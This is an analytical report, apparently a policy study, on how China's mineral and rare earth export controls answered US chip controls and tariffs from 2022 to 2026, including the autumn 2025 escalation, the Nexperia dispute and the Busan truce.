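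Micron was the second target. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a security review of the company's products and gave its reasons in a single sentence. Chinese rules call for such a review when an operator of critical infrastructure wants to buy something that may affect national security, or when a company with data on more than a million users plans to list shares abroad. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, found that neither condition seemed to fit. Regulators had gone beyond their published triggers before, when they reviewed the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2021. On 21 May 2023 the regulator reported "relatively serious" risks in Micron's products and barred infrastructure operators from buying them, according to Bloomberg (2023). The US Commerce Department said the finding had "no basis in fact" (Axios,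 *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk*, 2023).

Allen reports that Chinese diplomats privately admitted the Micron decision was retaliation for the October 2022 controls. He does not name them, and they had some reason to take credit after months of promising consequences. But Chinese legal commentary collected by DigiChina also suggests retaliation. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, wrote that people who followed the technology contest would find the reason in Washington's repeated changes to its export regulations. Japan and the Netherlands had announced their own curbs on chipmaking equipment that same March, so Beijing may have been responding to all three governments.

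The third move was export licensing for gallium and germanium, which the Ministry of Commerce announced on 3 July 2023 and applied from 1 August. Three days after the announcement, at the *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (July 6, 2023)*, a ministry spokesperson said the measure did not target any country and that China had told US and EU officials about it beforehand. When a reporter later asked about American plans for new limits on AI chips, she accused Washington of "abusing export control measures" but did not connect this to the gallium and germanium licensing.

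Allen read the gallium licences as a warning meant to deter the United States and its allies from going further. This is plausible, because the reporter's question shows that Beijing knew more chip limits were coming. If the licences were a warning, they failed, because Washington tightened its rules in October. They were also a weak test of deterrence, because the ministry had publicly denied targeting anyone.

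The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), issued on 17 October, closed a gap in the first rules. Those rules had restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia had slowed the connections and kept selling. The bureau dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, so sellers could no longer avoid the rules by splitting a banned chip into several smaller ones. It also extended the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad.

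On 20 October, three days later, China announced export controls on graphite. CSIS's *China's New Graphite Restrictions* (2023) called this a response to the American update. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2023) describes a more routine change to "temporary" controls that China had kept on eight graphite categories since 2006. The new order made the controls on the three most sensitive categories permanent and lifted them on the other five, which are used mostly in steelmaking and other basic industries. The ministry said it had carried out a full assessment first, and it had notified other governments in advance (China Services Info, *China includes 3 graphite items on dual-use export control list*, 2023).

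Officials could not have done that assessment in three days, and a government intent on punishment would have been unlikely to lift five controls. But Washington's update had been in the news since July, so the ministry could easily have held a finished order until the update came out. The ministry appears to have planned the order's contents in advance and chosen its release date to follow the update.

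China's next two steps had no obvious American trigger. The Carnegie Endowment records that the ministry banned exports of machinery for making rare earth magnets in December 2023, much as Washington and its allies restrict chipmaking machines, and required licences to export antimony from September 2024. In between, Washington revised its chip rules again in April 2024, and China imposed no new mineral control in reply. Beijing was clearly building a system of mineral controls on its own timetable, even if it also chose some dates for political effect.

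### December 2024

The 3 December notice banning gallium, germanium and antimony sales did not mention the American chip rule issued the day before. But the ministry's spokesperson complained the same day that Washington had politicised trade and technology and "abused export control measures" (Bloominglobal, *China strengthen export controls on relevant dual-use items to the United States*). This was the closest Beijing came in these years to saying that it had imposed a mineral control in response to a chip control. Two days later another ministry spokesman went back to calling the ban "a reasonable measure" to protect China's security (CCTV+, *China-Export Control/US/National Security*, 2024).

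Chinese officials had prepared in this case too, since the regulations behind the ban took effect the day before the American rule and must have taken far longer to write. But the earlier licensing requirements for gallium, graphite and antimony had applied to buyers in every country, and a government that was only reorganising its export controls would have had no need to single out the United States.

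China's market regulator opened an antitrust case against Nvidia on 9 December. It had approved the company's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in April 2020 with seven conditions (Caixin Global, *Nvidia Asserts Commitment to Fair Competition Amid China Antitrust Probe*, 2024), and now suspected a breach. The suspicion may have had some basis, because one condition required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, and American export controls had since barred it from selling them its best chips.

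Still, the timing of China's antitrust probe into Nvidia favours a political reading, and an open case can give negotiators more leverage than a closed one. Lim (2024), in *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’*, discussed the probe in the context of Donald Trump's approaching return to the White House. The regulator announced nothing decisive until 15 September 2025, when it issued a preliminary finding against Nvidia as American and Chinese negotiators began a second day of talks in Madrid (Bloomberg Government, *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks*, 2025).

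### Tariffs become the trigger, February to April 2025

On 1 February 2025 Trump ordered an additional 10% tariff on all Chinese goods, citing China's part in the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. This was a cross-domain move, since it used trade to press Beijing over drugs.

China replied on 4 February, minutes after the American tariff took effect, according to Malay Mail's *China expands critical mineral export controls after US imposes tariffs* (2025). It announced tariffs of 15% on American coal and liquefied natural gas and 10% on crude oil, farm machinery and some vehicles. It also required licences for exports of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium, opened an antitrust case against Google, and put the clothing group PVH and the gene-sequencing company Illumina on the unreliable entity list. In *China Imposes Retaliatory Tariffs and Non-Tariff Measures in Response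 to Trump Tariffs* (2025), the law firm White & Case reviewed the official documents and found that only the tariff notice named the American tariffs as its cause.

On 16 January, before Trump took office, a ministry spokesperson said that China would "in due course" add more strategic resources to its control list (Xinhua, *China to tighten dual-use exports*, 2025). This is good evidence that the controls on the five metals did not originate with the February tariff. The ministry may still have been preparing them as a response to Trump, who had been threatening China with new tariffs since November.

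China answered a second American tariff increase in March with duties on farm goods. On 2 April Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, including a further 34% on China. On 4 April Beijing matched the 34% and began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) also covered samarium-cobalt magnets, and the common neodymium magnets if they contained terbium or dysprosium. It applied to all destinations and did not mention tariffs. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that a spokesperson called such controls "a common international practice".

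The announcement sorts each element's metals, alloys, oxides and compounds into numbered control entries, with dozens of customs codes, and is too detailed to have been written in two days. But its release alongside the retaliatory tariff was probably not a coincidence, and it fits what happened in February. The ministry seems to have drafted controls in advance and timed their use to respond to Washington's moves.

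### Did rare earth exports stop in May 2025?

By mid-April 2025 the two countries' tariffs on each other had passed 100%. On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, they agreed to cut them for 90 days, the American rate from 145% to 30% and the Chinese from 125% to 10%. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. It was unclear whether this promise covered the licensing rules for rare earth exports. Washington considered them a countermeasure, but China's commerce ministry had never called them one and had applied them to every country.

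Within days of the announcement of the Geneva tariff deal, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to get them made. CSIS writes that after this guidance, in mid-May, China "stopped rare earth exports entirely".

Chinese customs data contradict the claim of a halt for rare earths as a whole. Exports rose 23% from April to 5,864.6 tonnes in May 2025, the highest monthly total in a year (The Standard, *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs*, 2025). Reuters' *China's May rare earth exports climb to four-month high* (2026) still used that figure for comparison in June 2026, so customs officials had not revised it away. For exports to have stopped halfway through May, traders would have had to ship the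 whole month's total in the first half, more than twice the average for a half-month that year (about 2,500 tonnes, based on exports of 24,827 tonnes from January to May).

This total is an imperfect test because it includes many rare earths that Beijing had not put under control and, as Bloomberg Tax's *China's Rare Earth Exports Recover Ahead of US Trade Talks* (2025) pointed out, leaves out magnets. The damage was in magnets. China shipped 1,238 tonnes of them in May, 53% less than in April and 74% less than a year earlier, according to customs data reported by GDN Online. It was the lowest monthly figure since February 2020. Half of April's volume would have been about 1,300 tonnes, so the May figure fits a complete stop in mid-month about as well as a whole month of slow licensing.

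Some of the fall came from how customs officers applied the rule. Most magnets did not need a licence, but they shared a customs code with those that did, according to *Rare earth permanent magnets exports in May 2025* (2025) by SMM, a Chinese metals-data firm. Under the April announcement, officers may hold any shipment while they question its declaration, so ordinary magnets waited at the port while exporters showed what was in them. April also included a few days before the controls began, which raises its figure in the comparison.

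The Ascend guidance is a doubtful explanation for the fall, because magnet shipments had already halved between March and April. Energy Connects' *China's Rare Earth Exports Recover Ahead of US Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report, says that China appeared to loosen its curbs after 12 May, but that Washington still accused Beijing of stalling. It adds that long lead times in the permit system may have caused the delays. The ministry has 45 working days to decide on an application, so an exporter who applied in early April could have waited until June without anyone in Beijing intending harm. Officials may well have slowed approvals further out of anger over Ascend, but CSIS's account rests on the order of events, and the customs data are too coarse to confirm it. CSIS could defend its claim if it limited it to licences for the controlled elements and magnets.

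### Washington retaliates in its turn

Washington responded to a mineral control with restrictions in four other fields, without waiting to find out whether the delays were deliberate. It used private letters to restrict sales of chip design software and ethane, and suspended licences for machine tools and aviation goods, including jet engine parts. CSIS judges that by then both governments were using export controls merely as bargaining chips.

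Washington restricted ethane because Chinese plants depended on American supplies, and Beijing chose gallium for the same kind of reason. The Commerce Department could argue that restricting design software would slow China's production of AI chips, but it could not argue that for ethane, which makes ethane the clearest example of a restriction chosen to exploit the other side's dependence.

American and Chinese officials met in London on 9 June with rare earths at the top of the agenda. Two days earlier, Beijing had said it had approved some export applications, without naming countries or industries. In the deal that followed, China agreed to license rare earth exports and the United States agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had designed that chip to fit under the 2023 limits, but Washington had restricted it in April. The United States also agreed to lift its new curbs and,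 according to CSIS, committed at least implicitly to issue no new export controls on China.

Washington had now traded away a chip control, the H20 restriction imposed only a few months earlier, as part of a deal for magnets. The Biden administration had always described its chip rules as non-negotiable security measures. The curb on design software lasted only weeks, but Beijing moved funding to Chinese software firms during the cut-off and, according to CSIS, felt no less urgency about replacing American suppliers once it was over.

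Nvidia said in July that it would resume H20 sales. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency that had ruled against Micron, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences, and on 11 August the two governments extended their tariff pause for another 90 days.

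### Which measures answered which

The table sets out the main moves and answers. A public link means that the government named the other side's move as a reason.

| Trigger | Answer | Days between | Domains | Public link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 7 Oct 2022 | China reviews Micron, 31 Mar 2023; partial ban, 21 May | 175; 226 | Chips → cybersecurity regulation | No |
| US chip controls, 7 Oct 2022; later Dutch equipment curbs | Gallium and germanium licences, 3 July 2023 | 269 from the US rule | Chips → minerals | No; China denied targeting any country |
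| US chip update, 17 Oct 2023 | Graphite controls, 20 Oct 2023 | 3 | Chips → minerals | No |
| US equipment and memory controls, 2 Dec 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony ban, 3 Dec 2024 | 1 | Chips → minerals | Partly; a spokesperson complained of US controls |
| The same | Nvidia antitrust case, 9 Dec 2024 | 7 | Chips → antitrust | No |
| US tariff order, 1 Feb 2025 | Chinese tariffs, 4 Feb 2025 | 3 | Tariffs → tariffs | Yes |
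| The same | Five-metal licences, Google case, two company listings, 4 Feb 2025 | 3 | Tariffs → minerals, antitrust, company blacklists | No |
| US tariffs, 2 Apr 2025 | Rare earth licences, 4 Apr 2025 | 2 | Tariffs → minerals | No |
| US guidance on Ascend chips, mid-May 2025 | Slower rare earth licences (disputed) | Unclear | Chips → minerals | No |
| Rare earth controls and delays, Apr–May 2025 | US curbs on design software, ethane, machine tools and aviation goods | Under ten weeks from 4 Apr | Minerals → software, energy, industrial goods, aviation | Partly; Washington accused China of stalling |

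A rough calculation shows how likely this close timing would be by chance. Between 3 July 2023 and 4 April 2025, a period of 641 days, China announced or applied seven controls on minerals and magnet-making. Four of them came no more than three days after a major American move. Suppose there were ten such American moves, each followed by a four-day window that includes the day of the move. The windows would cover 40 days, or about 6% of the period. If China had picked its dates at random, the chance of at least four of the seven controls falling in a window would be about one in 2,000.

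The result depends on which moves count as major. Washington blacklisted Chinese companies so often that, if every addition counted, almost any date would match one. With 30 moves instead of ten, the chance of a coincidental match rises to about 3%, which is still low. The calculation covers only the timing of the moves, not when Chinese officials drafted the controls. They had evidently drafted those on graphite, the five metals and the rare earths before the trigger.

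Chip controls are the most likely cause of the Micron decision and the December 2024 ban. They probably also led to the Nvidia case, though Trump's return could explain it instead. Their link to the gallium licences is looser, because the licences followed months of American, Japanese and Dutch curbs and no single one stands out. American tariffs explain the Chinese tariffs and the timing of the February and April 2025 mineral controls. The antimony licences, the ban on magnet-making machinery and most of the graphite order look like steps China would have taken anyway.

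China imposed its April 2025 rare earth licences, the measure that hurt foreign industry most, in response to a tariff. Chip controls became part of that dispute only in May, through the Ascend guidance, and by June the two governments were settling tariffs, magnets and AI chips together. The April licences are therefore not proof that China will answer chip controls with rare earths. The better precedent is December 2024, when China responded to chip controls by restricting exports of metals that American buyers needed very little of.

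Because the rules were planned in advance, American restraint would probably not have prevented them, but it might have affected how generously officials granted the licences. In May 2025 carmakers were waiting to find out how generous officials would be.

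## How did the dispute of autumn 2025 escalate, and why did it stop?

The settlement that restored rare earth licences in June 2025 held until 29 September, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security widened the reach of its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The list had covered only the organisations it named and any branches that were legally part of them, so a blacklisted company could set up a subsidiary under a new name and keep buying American goods until officials found and listed the subsidiary too. The new rule (Federal Register, 2025), known as the affiliates rule or the 50% rule, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations.

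The rule adds together the stakes held by listed companies, so a firm owned 30% by one and 25% by another falls under the restrictions. Sellers have to find out who owns their customers, and the bureau can penalise them for an honest mistake. The bureau said it wanted to stop evasion and spare itself the work of listing subsidiaries. It took the 50% threshold from the Treasury Department, which had long used it for financial sanctions. The rule took effect at once, with a temporary licence for some transactions until 28 November.

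The rule reached thousands of affiliates of Chinese companies because so many of those companies were on the list, although its text does not single out China. Trump and Xi had spoken by phone only ten days earlier, and Beijing thought it had shown goodwill by agreeing to a sale of TikTok. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Chinese officials saw the rule as violating the spirit of the Geneva truce. The bureau seems to have expected a modest effect. When it later suspended the rule, it estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that it would receive 245 fewer licence applications over the year. That figure leaves out sellers who would have dropped a doubtful customer without applying.

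### China's announcements of 9 October

China's Ministry of Commerce responded ten days later with six notices. According to tables from the law firm Pillsbury, the notices added five more rare earths, refining equipment, synthetic diamond products, advanced lithium batteries and graphite anode materials to the licensing list. One notice covered rare earth know-how and defined an export so broadly that teaching or taking a job with a foreign company could count.

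*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which applied to goods made outside China, alarmed other governments. A magnet maker in Germany, for example, would need Beijing's permission to sell to a customer in France if certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the product's value. A product made with Chinese refining or magnet-making technology could also need a licence. The notice listed the magnets that China had put under licence in April, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, which are blocks of material that chipmakers use to coat wafers with thin films.

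That list is much shorter than Trump's description of controls on "virtually every product they make". But the notice came with a template letter for exporters to pass to their customers, which extends the 0.1% test to any item that can be used independently. If officials applied the letter literally, finished machines containing such a magnet could also need a licence.

The ministry said it would, in principle, refuse licences for foreign military users and for companies on its own control lists, including subsidiaries at least 50% owned by them. The 50% provision closely resembles the American rule of ten days earlier. The ministry would decide case by case on goods used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials for producing those chips, and on goods for research on AI with potential military uses. The newsletter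 Geopolitechs called these terms almost identical to those in American chip controls. The terms for logic chips match closely, but those for memory differ more, since the American controls of 2022 set the threshold at 128 layers.

Those case-by-case reviews would have given Beijing a say over the suppliers of TSMC, Samsung and Micron, and so over the production of the chips that Washington was withholding from China. The notice did not define "potential military uses", and almost any capable AI model has some. In the podcast *Rare Earth Export Controls* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2025), Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, thought chipmaking would not stop, because the magnets are in the machines that make chips and companies had stockpiles. He was much less sure about the rest of manufacturing. Chris McGuire, a technology official in the Biden White House, doubted that China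 could enforce the notice, because Taiwan was unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors and barring TSMC's products from China would hurt China more.

Most of the package did not take effect immediately. The rules on foreign-made goods were to apply from 1 December, and Trump and Xi expected to meet at the end of October. Miller concluded that Beijing had designed the move for the negotiations. If so, Beijing was threatening before it acted, which it had not done with the gallium ban, and it gave Washington several weeks to avert most of the punishment.

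The ministry still did not say what Washington had to do. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), its spokesperson initially justified the controls by citing the diversion of rare earths to military uses. On 12 October, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures*, the ministry called them a normal refinement of its export control system. In the same statement, it complained that Washington had imposed a string of restrictions, including the affiliates rule, within 20 days of the September talks in Madrid.

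### Port fees, company cases and a tariff threat

A dispute over shipping escalated in the same two weeks. After a Section 301 investigation into Chinese shipbuilding, the US Trade Representative had decided in April to charge fees on Chinese ships at American ports from 14 October. China announced fees on American-linked ships from the same day, and the ministry called them countermeasures. As with the February tariffs, Beijing seems more willing to admit that it is retaliating when it responds with the same kind of measure. It also sanctioned five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, for helping Washington with its measures.

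On 10 October China's market regulator opened an investigation into the American chip designer Qualcomm over its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let cars communicate. Chinese customs officers were also stepping up checks for Nvidia chips at ports, after regulators discouraged companies from buying the less powerful models that Nvidia made for China. Beijing was therefore turning away some of the chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

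Trump called the mineral controls "shocking" and "out of the blue" that day, according to OPB's *Trump threatens tech export limits, new 100% tariff on Chinese imports* (2025). He threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November, or sooner, and American export controls on "any and all critical software". The German broadcaster DW calculated that the tariff would have brought the total tariff rate to 130%. Trump also threatened to cancel his meeting with Xi. Share prices plunged, and on Sunday 12 October he wrote that it would "all be fine". Two days later he suggested ending purchases of Chinese cooking oil.

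Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer gave a joint press conference on 15 October. Greer said the Chinese move "is not proportional retaliation", according to the *Washington Examiner*. But he and Bessent stressed that Washington did not want to escalate, as Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters. The next day China's commerce ministry said it would keep the controls but approve most applications (Trivium China, *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer*, 2025). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in Kuala Lumpur on 25 October and worked out the terms that Trump and Xi endorsed at Busan on 30 October.

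### Nexperia: the cost to third countries

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips, and a car contains hundreds of them. Washington put Nexperia's owner, the Chinese electronics group Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, in the package that preceded the gallium ban. The affiliates rule would have extended the same restrictions to Nexperia.

On 30 September, the day after the rule came out, the Dutch economy minister invoked a Cold War law on the supply of essential goods, which gave him the power to block Nexperia's decisions. An Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its chips to China to be cut up and packaged, so the ban stopped most of its supply. Carmakers could not quickly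 switch to other chips because they test and approve each component before using it. Volkswagen warned that production might stop, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada.

The Dutch government said it had intervened because of mismanagement and the risk that Nexperia's technology would leave Europe. The law firm Wiley judged in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* that the seizure was probably related to the affiliates rule. Dutch court records support that view, showing that American officials told Dutch diplomats in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to escape the coming restrictions. The American rule probably explains the timing of the seizure, although the Dutch also had their own reasons for it.

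An American rule contributed to a Dutch intervention, which led to a Chinese export ban that stopped a Japanese company's production line in Mexico. None of the carmakers had any influence over the rule. Washington and Beijing then reached a deal without the Dutch government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese promise to let trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume. China began to exempt civilian shipments in early November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. By then Nexperia's Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, and the fight over who controlled the company continued.

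### What the truce suspended

The two governments put most of the terms into effect between 7 and 10 November.

| | Suspended or removed | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Affiliates rule, until 9 November 2026 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since 2022; the Entity List itself |
| US tariffs | 10 points of the fentanyl tariff; a 24-point "reciprocal" tariff stayed suspended | 10% fentanyl tariff, 10% reciprocal tariff and older Section 301 tariffs |
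| US port fees | One-year suspension | – |
| Chinese export controls | The six notices of 9 October, until 10 November 2026; the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, until 27 November 2026 | Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) and five other metals (February 2025); ban on dual-use sales to the US military |
| Other Chinese measures | Port fees and Hanwha sanctions, for one year; retaliatory tariffs since March 2025 | 10% tariff on American goods |

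Neither government's account of the deal mentions the chip controls, which had started the contest. Washington had kept its near-ban on the most powerful chips out of the London talks in June, according to *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. The Busan terms also left the near-ban in place.

The accounts also differ on licences and investigations. According to the White House, China would end its investigations of American chip companies and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would amount to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the Outcomes of China-U.S. Economic and Trade Consultations*, China's commerce ministry mentioned neither general licences nor an end to investigations. It said only that the two sides had agreed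 on how to handle "individual cases involving relevant enterprises". Chinese law better supports the ministry's narrower version, since the April 2025 licensing requirements for rare earths remained in force. GvW (2025), a German law firm, also notes that the ministry suspended only one clause of the 2024 ban. It remained illegal for traders in any country to pass Chinese dual-use goods to the American military.

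Like China's gallium ban, the affiliates rule would return automatically, on 10 November 2026, unless officials acted, as they later did.

### Why it stopped

The simplest explanation for why the dispute stopped is that both governments feared the damage it would cause. Damage already done is a less convincing explanation because few of the measures had started. Trump's tariff was due to begin on 1 November, and most of the Chinese licensing on 8 November or 1 December. But both governments knew from the spring what damage would follow. Miller recalled that the White House had been very sensitive in April and May to disruption in car supply chains. China had reason for caution too, because exports were one of the few things still driving its economy during a long property slump. The core exchange was also reciprocal. According to the compliance data company Kharon, Bessent said that Washington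 was suspending the affiliates rule "in return for" the suspension of China's rare earth licensing.

Other observers thought China had won. The Wire China (2025), a news magazine, wrote that the rare earth restrictions had forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, also credits Beijing's threats with securing the pause, although he expects American leverage over chips to last longer. The best evidence for this view is the exchange, in which Washington set aside a rule that was already in force and that it had defended as necessary for national security, while China gave up controls that had mostly not taken effect.

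China's threat succeeded, but that does not establish escalation dominance, because nobody tested whether Washington could have matched the next step. McGuire proposed mirroring the Chinese notice by requiring American licences from 1 December for all chips at 14 nanometres or below bound for China. He thought Washington still held escalation dominance in technology as a whole. Miller doubted that such a threat would be credible, because it would hit the supply chains for smartphones and much else, and he thought Beijing could tolerate more pain. China also made concessions for the truce. It suspended its gallium ban, which predated the dispute, and, according to the White House, promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year. It obtained no relief from the chip controls, though it may not have pressed for any while its customs officers were stopping Nvidia shipments.

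A bargain between the leaders would explain the date and the odd mixture of terms, which covered soybeans and fentanyl as well as export controls. According to analysts who had spoken to Chinese officials, Beijing blamed the affiliates rule on hawks in the administration and wanted to get Trump's attention (*China Got Trump's Attention but Renewed a Risky Game of Chicken*, The New York Times, 2025). Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said Beijing was reminding Trump to take a "hands-on approach" to China. Beijing had grounds for hope, since in 2018 Trump had lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's personal request. But the theory about the hawks has a weakness, because the bureau had consulted four other departments, according to the rule's text, and one was the Treasury, whose secretary was leading the talks with China. Bessent and He had the terms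 ready before Busan, so the summit probably served more as a deadline than as the place where the two sides compromised.

Some analysts thought that Beijing had blundered and then retreated. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the Times that "the Chinese miscalculated". The EU's trade commissioner had accused China of weaponising its minerals and called for a joint G7 response. The ministry's repeated assurances that its controls were not bans suggest that it had not expected such a reaction. But it never conceded that the controls were a mistake, and it suspended them without repealing them. The Times' experts thought Beijing had probably drafted the controls well in advance, and some suspected it was only waiting for a pretext. Misjudgement explains the quarrel's rapid growth better than it explains the truce.

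The evidence best fits the explanation that the dispute stopped because of the damage expected from further escalation, with the summit as a deadline. Washington conceded more on export controls, so China's threat clearly had force, but neither side escalated far enough to show which could have gone further.

### Had Washington foreseen the reaction?

Bloomberg reported in June that officials had already drafted the rule on subsidiaries and were debating when they could issue it without disrupting the trade talks. The warning to Dutch diplomats came the same month. Washington therefore had more than three months to consider how Beijing might respond, and it issued the rule ten days after a friendly call between the presidents.

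The scale of China's response still seems to have surprised the White House. Swanson and Tobin wrote in The New York Times that the administration "seemed caught off guard", and Trump said China had blindsided him. Another Times report, quoted in Political Wire's *How a Trade War with China Flared Back Up* (2025), described Chinese commentators who were just as sure that Washington had started the dispute. The affiliates rule had surprised Beijing too.

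The general direction of the Chinese response was predictable, because China had used rare earths in April and had claimed authority over re-exports since December 2024. Controls on magnets made in other countries were harder to predict, since China had never imposed anything like them. No public record shows that American officials had considered that possibility or planned what to offer if it happened. McGuire had warned on 10 October against retaliating with measures that Washington wanted for its own security, because it would then have to give them up when China backed down. The affiliates rule was not retaliation, but Washington traded it away three weeks later.

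## How effective are minerals as an answer to chip controls?

In October 2025 China threatened to withhold rare earths, and Washington suspended the affiliates rule. The threat will work again only if foreign manufacturers still depend on Chinese refiners. Similarly, American chip controls lose their force once Chinese companies can make or obtain comparable chips.

### What makes a chokepoint

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued that economic networks concentrate power, whereas liberal scholars of international relations had long expected global trade and finance to disperse it by making every country depend on many others. New users join whichever hub already has the most users, so the biggest hub keeps growing and becomes very hard to replace. For example, European and American banks founded the messaging service SWIFT in 1973 to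 replace slow, insecure telegrams and telex. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 financial institutions, and a bank without it had few practical ways to arrange payments abroad.

A government with authority over such a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do that, it needs a network that runs through one or a few hubs, physical or legal control of those hubs, and domestic laws that let officials use that control. The United States, for example, could make American internet companies hand over data, but it had no institutions for cutting another country off from the internet.

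Farrell and Newman think their theory is unlikely to apply to commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Rare earth ore comes close to that description because many countries have deposits. The theory fits refined rare earths and magnets much better, because China makes most of them and has had a comprehensive export control law since 2020.

Export licensing gives China information about foreign companies even when officials approve every application. According to *Beijing hold'em*, a study from the European Council on Foreign Relations, European companies had to disclose sensitive commercial information to get rare earths in 2025. If officials know which factories use which magnets, they can target later restrictions more precisely.

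### Why the last few points of market share matter

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant state that threatens to withhold an input unless a foreign company or government makes a concession. The target gives in only if conceding hurts it less than losing the input would. The dominant state's power is therefore the difference between how well off the target is with the input and without it.

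The power a state gains from controlling a mineral's supply grows disproportionately as it nears full control. Controlling 95% gives it much more power than controlling 85%, because the extra 10% of supply available from other countries may be enough for a medium-sized economy to hold out.

A standard formula from trade economics shows how steep the effect can be. Let s be the share of a manufacturer's spending on an input that goes to the supplier that cuts it off. Let e be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the manufacturer can switch between suppliers. The cut-off multiplies the cost of the input by:

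(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

If e is 3, a value used here only for illustration, the cost rises to 4.5 times its old level when the lost supplier had 95% of the spending, 2.6 times when it had 85%, and 1.4 times when it had 50%. Reducing the supplier's share from 95% to 85% before a ban therefore helps the buyer more than reducing it from 85% to 50%. The formula understates the buyer's cost in the first months after a ban because it assumes that other suppliers can expand at their old prices.

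China's share of rare earth refining recently fell from over 90% to 85%. The drop was small, but it came in the range where small changes matter most. Dependence is higher than this average suggests for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, for which buyers still rely almost entirely on Chinese processing, as Camba notes.

In the model, other countries anticipate coercion and subsidise their own suppliers in advance. A dominant state can therefore gain by committing to use its power sparingly, since customers then have less reason to look for other suppliers. Beijing has made no such commitment. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls by just two months. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) called this a reminder that Beijing decides whether the controls apply.

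A companion paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), helps explain why chip controls are easier to enforce than mineral bans are to exploit. In the paper, a state that coerces companies directly can exploit the difference between what its demand costs the company and what it is worth to the state. An equipment maker that drops one Chinese customer loses some sales, while Washington may value blocking those sales far more highly. Beijing needs the American government to change policy, so its mineral controls have to hurt enough to outweigh the value Washington puts on the chip rules.

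### Deterrence by dependence

In RAND's *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook*, Ghiretti, Taylor and Ellis (2025) found no formal Chinese doctrine for discouraging economic coercion, but they did find a coherent system. China protects its critical sectors, encourages foreign dependence, keeps retaliatory tools ready, uses them consistently enough to be believed, and prepares its population for economic shocks.

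RAND's *Breaking Down China's Economic Deterrence Playbook* (2025) separates deterrence by denial, entanglement and punishment. Denial means persuading an adversary that an attack will fail, entanglement means showing it that ties with China would make the attack costly, and punishment means warning it of a counterattack. In the chip dispute, a Chinese industry that could do without Nvidia would be denial, and the gallium ban was punishment. Ghiretti and colleagues see Beijing shifting towards "deterrence by dependence", in which other countries hold back because they need Chinese supplies more than China needs theirs.

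Some analysts judge China's mineral export controls effective, and that may be true against smaller economies. When rare earth delays stopped some European production lines in 2025, the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) thought the disruption might have been a deliberate warning to the EU. But Washington tightened its chip controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025, after China had shown it would retaliate.

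In the RAND account, Ghiretti and colleagues think repeated retaliation builds credibility, but in the economists' model, Clayton and colleagues expect overuse to drive customers away. Both effects are probably real, so each time Beijing retaliates, its next threat becomes more believable but less harmful.

### What the controls did to prices, supplies and factories

The number of mineral tariff codes under Chinese export control has tripled since 2023, according to the IEA. Prices of the small-market minerals used in high technology and defence have more than doubled since they began rising in 2024, and the price of tungsten rose sixfold. Strong demand caused part of these increases, so they overstate the effect of the controls.

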